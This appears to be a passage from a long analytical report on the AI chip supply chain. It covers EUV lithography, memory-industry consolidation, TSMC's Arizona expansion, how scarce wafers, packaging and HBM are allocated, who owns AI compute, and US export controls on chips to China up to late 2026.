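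Japanese researchers printed the first EUV patterns in the mid-1980s. From 1997, Intel and other American chipmakers paid for research at US national laboratories, and ASML later joined them. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but their light source was far too weak for factory use. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC together bought 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion and contributed another €1.38 billion to its research. The following year, ASML bought Cymer, the American company that was developing the light source. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV around 2019, more than 30 years after the first experiments.

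Nikon, ASML's main competitor in older lithography, built EUV prototypes but never sold a production machine. A new competitor would also have to replace ASML's suppliers. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser, both to specifications they worked out with ASML over many years.

The market is also small. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, for €8.3 billion, nearly all of them to five chipmakers. A rival that spent decades on development and then won half of those orders could spread the cost over just 22 machines a year. Customers would gain from a second supplier, but they would probably have to pay for most of its development, as they did for part of ASML's.

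ASML's customers have some bargaining power because there are so few of them. TSMC will not use High-NA EUV, ASML's newest and most expensive type of machine, until 2030, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production by then.

### How memory went from twenty producers to three

The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones. CNAS attributes this to repeated booms and busts. When demand rises, prices rise and every producer orders new factories, which open years later, often at the same time. Supply then exceeds demand and prices collapse.

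The busts are severe because most of a memory maker's costs are fixed. Suppose a memory chip costs $16 to make, of which $10 pays for the factory and $6 for materials, labour and power. If the price drops to $7, the producer loses $9 on each chip, but it would lose $10 if it stopped production, because it would still have to pay for the factory. So it keeps producing, as do its competitors, until one of them runs out of money. Standard DRAM from different makers is also nearly interchangeable, so a producer can't easily charge more than the others.

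Intel left the DRAM business in 1985. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida. The remaining firms gained market share but became very wary of building too much capacity. Newcomers, with the main exception of China's CXMT, have to take the same risk with less money in reserve.

### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Spending on AI chips surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but CNAS found from company accounts that TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. TSMC's capital spending fell from $36.3 billion in 2022 to $30.4 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024. Building a fab takes two to four years, so the lower investment still limited output in 2026.

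Both had just been through a bust. During the pandemic, buyers who feared shortages ordered the same chips from several suppliers at once. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders, many of which then disappeared. Memory makers were losing money in 2023 when they cut their investment.

TSMC now gives less weight to what its customers say they need. Wei says each customer tells the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI companies each honestly expect to win half the market, their orders add up to 150% of it. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

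TSMC's investment has since risen steeply. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, puts it at $40 billion to $41 billion for 2025, with an initial 2026 budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. TSMC raised that budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July. In October, it raised its sales forecast again but left the investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei said customers were still increasing their requests and he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would grow or shrink, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

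A less charitable explanation is that suppliers with few competitors gain from keeping capacity scarce. The evidence doesn't clearly show whether they held back for this reason or out of prudence. The 2023 cuts look like prudence, at least for the memory makers, because they had too much capacity and were losing money. By 2026, their margins were so high that they had less reason to expand quickly. TSMC has more to lose from a long shortage, since customers who can't get its wafers may help Samsung or Intel improve.

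### TSMC in Arizona

Arizona is the best test of how quickly leading-edge production can move. TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 with a $12 billion budget, which it has since raised to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 fabs and packaging plants for that sum, or about $22 billion each. The plan has no firm timetable; Wei told investors that the schedule depends on the market.

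GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, give the status of the individual fabs:

| Arizona fab | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | in volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | building complete; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | equipment due from September 2027; volume production due by 2030 |
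| Fourth | not announced | site preparation had begun by July |
| Fifth | not announced | construction began on 4 December; no production date |

The first fab took between three and four years to build and start up after construction began in 2021, much longer than in Taiwan. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, against about two in Taiwan, but its count for the first fab seems to start with the announcement in 2020.

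TSMC (2022) planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, but American customers persuaded the company to move it up to 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Even after the building is finished and the machines arrive, preparing the production lines can take up to another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025).

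TSMC's first Arizona fab has yields that match those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city has an interest in good news, but the fab's profit is consistent with its claim. In the second quarter of 2026, the fab made just under NT$19 billion in profit on revenue of more than NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion), as 何 (2026) reports in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*. That revenue was only about 3% of TSMC's total. Some of the AI chips made there have to go to Taiwan for packaging, because TSMC only began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026.

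Once all the announced fabs are finished, Arizona should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. If the rest is in Taiwan, the concentration index by country for that capacity will fall from 10,000 to 5,800. The index by firm will not change, since TSMC will own all the capacity. The new fabs reduce the danger from an earthquake or a war in Taiwan, but they don't give Nvidia or Google another supplier to bargain with.

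### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel and Samsung already know how to run leading-edge fabs. Their main problem is a lack of customers. Intel opened a new fab in Arizona in October 2025 for its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, mainly to make its own processors. It had postponed its Ohio fabs from 2025 to 2030 or later. Samsung planned to start production in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, but delayed the fab because too few customers had signed up. In July 2025, Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla.

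By July 2026, several American companies were in talks with TSMC's competitors, according to an analyst on TSMC's earnings call. Intel may be able to enter packaging faster than chipmaking. Participants on the call also discussed growing interest in EMIB-T, Intel's alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC's C.C. Wei welcomed it because TSMC's own packaging shortage was limiting its customers' growth, and packages made elsewhere could still contain TSMC's dies.

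Rapidus is the most ambitious newcomer outside China. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. It had no chipmaking experience and licensed the basic technology from IBM. It made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aimed for mass production in 2027. Five years from founding to production would be very fast, given that TSMC needs five to seven years for a new process. IBM had already done much of the early research, but Rapidus still had to achieve a good yield on dies with billions of transistors.

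Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project, Terafab. Wei responded in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory. Such a deal would add supply sooner than a new firm could, but TSMC would still be in charge of production.

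### Could TSMC make memory?

Liu's *TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending* reported in November 2026 that TSMC was considering making memory chips. According to two people with direct knowledge, it had begun to draw up plans for 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request. Unlike HBM, which stacks finished memory dies, 3D DRAM stacks the memory cells inside each die. TSMC could build a new fab or convert an existing one, as Micron is doing with a Taiwanese site it bought for $1.8 billion, according to Parekh.

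TSMC has some relevant experience. It made standard memory chips until 2008, and the executive reportedly leading the 3D DRAM effort used to run Micron's operations in Taiwan. But TSMC responded that it remains focused on its foundry business, and industry figures in Taiwan thought a large-scale entry unlikely in the near term (Hsiao, 2026, *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*). All three memory makers are also developing 3D DRAM, but volume production is probably years away for any company, so TSMC's plans would not ease the current shortage even if the report is right.

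### Do subsidies work?

Akimitsu argues that industrial policy can make the supply chain less concentrated. The argument is persuasive for gallium, which other countries could produce, but less so for leading-edge chips, because new entrants lack decades of practice.

The strongest historical evidence that subsidies work is TSMC, which got nearly half of its initial capital from Taiwan's government in 1987, when private investors were reluctant. Goldberg and colleagues also conclude that government support has been vital to the chip industry's growth. Both points are limited as evidence because almost every chipmaking country has subsidised its firms, including those that failed. Elpida, for example, received public money from Japan in 2009 and went bankrupt three years later.

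Support for research has a mixed record too. Irwin and Klenow studied Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers that the US government helped to fund from 1988. Together, its members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, which Irwin and Klenow took as a sign that sharing results had reduced duplicate work. Sharing results may have made existing firms more efficient, but it did not create a new one.

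Recent subsidies have moved production more than they have created competitors. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the United States awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants for its first three Arizona fabs, and the first now makes chips at a profit. Intel won a larger award but still postponed its Ohio fabs. In 2025 it also cancelled a project in Germany, where the government had promised it nearly €10 billion. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that government money is welcome but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust matter more. TSMC has an interest in saying this because it has all three, but Intel's experience supports the claim.

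Nobody knows how much TSMC would have built in Arizona without government pressure. The Commerce Department credits the latest $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan, while TSMC stresses demand from its American customers. Tariffs, subsidies and customers' fear of a war over Taiwan all give TSMC reasons to build in the United States, so we can't tell from the announcement alone which of them mattered.

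Production abroad also has higher running costs, which a one-off grant can offset only temporarily. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. At its mid-2026 revenue, 3 points come to about $1.2 billion a quarter, so the $6.6 billion in grants would cover less than a year and a half. This estimate is rough because it includes fabs in Japan and Germany and leaves out American tax credits. TSMC's high margins let it absorb the extra cost, but a new competitor would have to pay it while still learning to make chips that work.

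## When chips are scarce, who gets them?

New fabs take years to build, so for now TSMC and the memory makers have to divide their current output among customers who all want more. CNAS reports that in November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put demand for the company's most advanced processes at roughly three times its output.

### How the shortage moved

Packaging, HBM and logic wafers have each been the scarcest input for AI chips at some point since 2023.

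| Period | Scarcest step in making AI chips |
|---|---|
| 2023 | packaging |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | packaging |
| Rest of 2025 | high-bandwidth memory |
| First half of 2026 | leading-edge wafers, with memory still short |
| July to December 2026 | packaging short again, alongside wafers and memory |

In late 2024, four US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were buying nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI. TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025, and memory became a tighter limit on chip production than packaging. Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed that market. The US designers soon needed more memory than the loss of Chinese sales had freed up, because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much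 as the H200.

Wafers were the next component to run short. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run at or above 100%, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Customers have already booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

Packaging capacity seemed to be recovering in May 2026, when CNAS quoted SemiAnalysis describing it as "tight but easing". By 16 July, Wei was calling it "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). It was still short on 4 December, when *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the head of Amazon's chip business was urging suppliers to expand faster.

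One likely reason is that packages are getting bigger. 张 reports that TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest possible die and is developing versions nine and fourteen times the die's size. The largest die is about 8.5 square centimetres and a standard wafer about 707, so a CoWoS wafer fits at most 16 of the current packages, nine of the next size or five of the largest. TSMC can therefore process many more packaging wafers without finishing many more packages. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports industry talk of 200,000 wafers a month, which would exaggerate the growth in finished chips for the same reason.

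Even so, packaging is probably the easiest of the three shortages to fix. Chen puts the wait for packaging equipment at at least seven to nine months, whereas a fab takes two to four years. TSMC does not plan to start production at an additional 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan until 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

Some companies are limited more by electricity than by chips. CNAS found that electricity for data centres was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. Companies that expect a power shortage order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

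### How much can AI companies take from other buyers?

The four US designers took 80 to 85% of CoWoS output once that shortage eased, and nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But they used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers, because phones, personal computers and network equipment need those wafers too.

These shares limit how much the four could gain by outbidding everyone else. Buyers with a share *s* of a fixed supply can multiply their purchases by at most 1/*s*.

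| Component | Share of the four designers | Most they could buy, relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | nearly 100% | hardly more |
| CoWoS packaging | 80–85% | 1.18 to 1.25 times |
| Leading-edge wafers | 11% | about 9 times |

The four designers would have needed only about 12% of everyone else's wafers to double their own. So in 2025, a designer with enough money could still get more logic dies, but making more HBM required new production lines.

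The wafer figure understates the competition in 2026. It combines 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, as Epoch AI explains, and AI chips have been moving to the scarcer 3-nanometre lines. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to 郑. The computing category also includes ordinary processors, so its share can't be compared directly with the 11%, but phone makers clearly have less chip-making capacity left to lose.

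AI companies can also take memory from other buyers indirectly, because HBM and standard DRAM are made in the same factories. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. The wafer space used for one B300's memory could have produced 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of standard DRAM, enough for 72 to 96 phones with 12 gigabytes each. In May, CNAS cited forecasts that scarce and expensive memory would shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the phone market by 13% in 2026.

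### Why the highest bidder doesn't always win

Chipmakers often commit their capacity years ahead under long contracts, so a late buyer may find nothing for sale at any price. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs. If TSMC instead auctioned its wafers every month, the richest AI companies would probably win most of them.

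TSMC's fear of another bust also makes steady customers such as Apple valuable enough to keep capacity for, even at lower prices.

Prices have risen, but probably not enough to match demand to supply. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise in packaging prices, which TSMC has not confirmed. Memory makes up about two-thirds of a leading AI chip's component cost, so packaging is at most a third. A 20% increase in packaging prices would therefore add less than 7% to the component cost, too little to put off many buyers when demand is this strong.

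Customers can improve their position by paying for the supplier's expansion. A customer that pays in advance takes on much of the loss the supplier would otherwise bear if demand collapsed. Major customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix and to buy the EUV machines for them. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia's billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, which should provide extra capacity in 2027 and 2028. AMD has made similar investments, according to *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026).

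A company that has reserved capacity can also choose what to make with it. When uncertainty over export rules held up sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia switched the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, for which it had firm orders from American companies.

### What happens to a newcomer with a good design?

Suppose a start-up has designed an excellent AI chip and has the money to make the 100,000 it wants. Each chip, like Nvidia's Blackwell, needs two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If a wafer yields 53 good dies, the start-up needs about 3,800 wafers, less than a week's output of a fab that processes 20,000 a month. It also needs 800,000 HBM stacks, about a ninth of what Samsung shipped to China in December 2024.

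The order is small for the industry, but the start-up needs all three components at once. Before it has sold any chips, it has to persuade TSMC and at least one memory maker to give it capacity that established customers also want.

Switching to less advanced production may not help much. Older processes and outside packaging firms have also become short of capacity, leaving some designers with orders they can't fill (Chen, 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*). Working with a larger company that already has capacity at TSMC would probably be quicker, but the start-up would have to give up some of its profit and independence.

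Allocations can still shift among established customers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon won more 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 by sending more AI chip designs into production, although Nvidia and Apple still had the largest allocations. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). AMD and Amazon have both been TSMC customers for years, so their gains are little evidence that a start-up could also get more capacity.

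### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that ownership had also shifted from the public sector to companies, whose share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

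Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates on chip sellers' revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company reports, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the data, although they are among the largest users.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates compute use separately. The table gives rough figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

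| Company | Owned | Used to develop and run its leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | probably less than half of its working chips |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | perhaps half |
| OpenAI | very little | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | very little | at least 1 million |
| xAI | most of what it used | 600,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI disclosed that its rented data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI converted this into 1.7 million H100-equivalents using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, so OpenAI was using between 10 and 15% of the running total. The five companies together probably used less than half. Much of the rest of Google's and Meta's compute goes to recommending videos and advertisements or, in Google's case, to serving cloud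 customers.

Renting lets a developer use chips without raising the money to buy them, but the developer then depends on companies that may also be its competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which develops the rival Gemini models. In 2026, it also agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Google and Meta can give their own researchers priority at any time, while a renter can count on only the chips its contract guarantees.

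A developer that rents enough compute can still influence what the hyperscalers build. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the two largest independent developers started with 20% of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since chip production may not keep up. The hyperscalers' share of ownership could therefore stay stable even if who uses the chips changes a lot.

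### Where are the chips?

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and domestic production that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, because American companies own data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

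Estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 15% because they measure different things:

| China's share | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|
| just over 5% | chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones |
| about 10% | chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones |
| 10.8% | the 16-bit speed of known computing clusters whose location is confirmed |
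| 15% | the performance of known AI computing clusters in May 2025 |

Smuggling explains part of the difference between the first two. Just over 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents is a little more than 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought another 660,000 into China through 2025, which would raise China's share to about 8 or 9%. Across the full range of Epoch's smuggling estimates, the share would be between 7 and 13%. Customs records may include some of these chips. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

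The two highest figures come from Epoch AI's list of known clusters. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* calculated the 10.8% from the 482 clusters, out of 786 on the list, that have a confirmed location and performance. The 15% is Epoch AI's own figure. Neither figure includes unidentified clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as lower bounds because information about Chinese computing is limited. The cluster data is also older, and China's share of ownership has since fallen.

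The customs estimate is probably the best of the four for showing where the chips are, because it doesn't depend on finding individual clusters. But all four may understate what Chinese companies can use. Epoch AI notes that these companies also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally permit, and none of the estimates counts those chips as China's.

### Do Google's and Amazon's own chips relieve the shortage?

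Google's TPUs are now a serious alternative to Nvidia's chips in quantity as well as performance. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as much compute as in the previous quarter. That is about half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Amazon's Trainium programme is smaller but substantial. Anthropic uses Trainium2 chips at an Amazon campus in Indiana, which had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of them at the end of 2025.

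Google's and Amazon's own chips weaken Nvidia's control over design and prices. 潘 reports in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* that a seller of Nvidia servers told The Information that Nvidia can ask almost any price, and that Nvidia's gross margin has risen by 15 to 20 percentage points over the past few years. Google and Amazon avoid paying that margin on their own chips, and can also offer customers such as Anthropic another source of compute.

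But they add much less to the total supply than you'd expect from their numbers. They use the same wafers, packaging and HBM as Nvidia's chips, so a wafer used for TPUs can't be used for Nvidia GPUs. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough CoWoS capacity. DIGITIMES reports that Amazon's chip business is staying with TSMC and its other Taiwanese suppliers instead of adding Samsung or Intel as a second source.

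TPUs and Trainium could increase the world's useful compute if they did more work with each wafer and each gigabyte of HBM than Nvidia's chips do. Ironwood's good results per dollar don't show that they do, because Nvidia's high margin makes its chips expensive even if they use components efficiently. TSMC benefits from having more designers compete for its wafers. For now, the hyperscalers' own chips change who earns the profit and who gets the scarce components more than they increase the total number of AI chips.

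### Who is priced out?

Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but CNAS found that the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised median comes from only 36 listings, and large customers can often negotiate discounts.

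Customers who rent by the hour without a long contract have faced the steepest increases. 潘 reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% in June, and that Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of GPU time by about 20% in July. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius raised prices for four Nvidia models by another 17 to 21% in October. If both Nebius increases applied to a customer's chip, the customer would pay about 52 to 57% more than in May.

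A research group that rents eight H100s for 100 days uses 19,200 chip-hours. That costs $28,800 at $1.50 an hour, $52,600 at the October transaction price and $67,800 at the median advertised price. The difference could pay for a good part of a research assistant's salary. The 7 million chip-hours Meta used to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $19 million to $25 million at October prices, which a well-funded start-up could still raise.

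The largest developers can pay far more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for its share of the two Colossus data centres. That would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent if it covered only the 300,000 in Colossus 1. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the true rate is lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium to get so much compute at once.

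Buying chips instead of renting them doesn't solve a small group's problem. A full rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 systems costs about $5 million, and one buyer expected to pay about $7 million for a Vera Rubin rack. The cost of some server parts can change by 40% in a week, so sellers guarantee their prices only briefly. A university that needs months to approve a purchase may find that its quote has expired.

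Prices don't rise steadily, however. One model developer told The Information that rents had doubled within a month or two, then fallen somewhat over the next two weeks. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so a higher rent doesn't always mean each calculation costs more. But when supply is short, cloud companies may reserve more servers for large customers, leaving fewer for small ones even at the higher price. CNAS warns that academics could lose access to the computing they need for basic research, and wants Congress to spend more on public computing for them.

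## How do states use control of the chip supply, and what does it mean for armed forces?

Prices and long contracts mostly determine who gets AI chips, but a government can exclude a buyer altogether. Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's newest chips because the United States refuses to license the sale. It can do this because the supply chain depends on so few firms, and their governments can order them to comply.

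### How control of a supplier becomes power over other states

Many economic networks come to depend on a few hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain two ways a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states. It can cut them off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information from whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every prisoner.

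One example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, so a country whose banks lose access has great trouble trading. The United States and Europe together could monitor SWIFT's traffic and cut banks off from the service. The United States could also monitor the internet, because a large share of traffic passed through American companies and US intelligence agencies collected it, but no law let the government order those companies to cut other countries off. To use a network in both ways, a state therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory.

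Farrell and Newman also describe limits to this power. Oil has too many sellers for any one state to control, and a country with little foreign trade would lose little if cut off. When several countries share the hubs, their governments have to agree to use the power. Using it also weakens it over time, because the targets look for alternatives. After the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its whole reliance on foreign chips.

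Chip controls are technically harder to work around than payment controls, because a country cut off from EUV machines has to learn how to build them. If it were cut off from SWIFT, it could quickly write its own messaging software, though it might struggle to persuade foreign banks to use it.

### Free software, licensed chips

American export law treats frameworks and chips differently. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software from these regulations once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A developer in Shanghai can therefore download PyTorch without an export licence, although separate sanctions laws may restrict dealings with particular people and countries.

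The rule has two exceptions, one for encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. Neither has much to do with training neural networks. According to BIS, public encryption source code is no longer subject to the regulations once its developer sends an email notification. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* says projects may need to send the notification only if they include non-standard cryptography. The European Union also excludes software in the public domain from certain controls, according to the foundation.

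Software that is free of charge can still be subject to export rules. Anyone can download Nvidia's cuBLAS library, but its licence restricts what people may do with copies, so it probably does not count as "published" under those rules.

AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines can all need US licences, even when they are made and shipped entirely outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan but relies on American design software and American deposition and etching machines, so the United States has legal authority over chips shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia.

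Controlling chips but not software frameworks makes practical sense, because anyone with a copy of PyTorch can duplicate it, while every additional H100 has to be manufactured. American courts have also recognised source code as a form of speech, which would make a ban on publishing frameworks hard to defend.

### The controls from 2022 to 2025

| Date | What the United States did | Main reason |
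|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | required licences to send China fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools, and restricted Americans' work at advanced Chinese fabs | to limit China's use of AI and supercomputers for weapons and military planning |
| October 2023 | tightened the chip thresholds and covered more countries | Nvidia had designed chips just below the first thresholds |
| December 2024 | added high-bandwidth memory and more tools | China needs the memory for its own AI chips |
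| January 2025 | announced limits on chip exports to most countries, and new checks for foundries | to stop chips reaching China through other countries or other firms' orders |
| April 2025 | required licences for Nvidia's H20 | the H20 was legal but good at inference |
| May to July 2025 | dropped the worldwide limits and allowed the H20 again | protests from industry and allies, and trade talks with China |
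| December 2025 | announced a plan to allow H200 sales to China | to keep Chinese customers for American firms and collect a share of the revenue |

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the banned A100 but had slower links. BIS then dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and an H100, which performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, has a TPP of about 16,000.

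Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,400 but reads its memory faster than an H100, which made it slow for training but attractive for running chatbots. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 restriction, and counts these as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The same money would have bought more than 500,000 H100s at their release price.

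The AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits issued in January 2025, would have capped AI chip imports by countries from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculated that each country could have imported roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, half the number OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

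The H200 plan reversed earlier policy. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the threshold. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had lobbied for the plan, arguing that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

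By then, the controls served several aims. USCC's *U.S.-China Economics and Trade Relations* (2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress, notes that the US and Chinese governments had used them as leverage in trade talks. A control that a government may trade away for soybeans or minerals is less useful for security, because neither chipmakers nor allies can count on it to last.

### The law and the sales in December 2026

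Very few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing turned most deliveries away, which seems to have limited exports more than American reluctance did. Three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

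China let in the first H200 chips in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 under its American licence, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, or 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November, and left such sales out of its forecast. The law still allows BIS to license H200s for China, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain banned.

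Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November. BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

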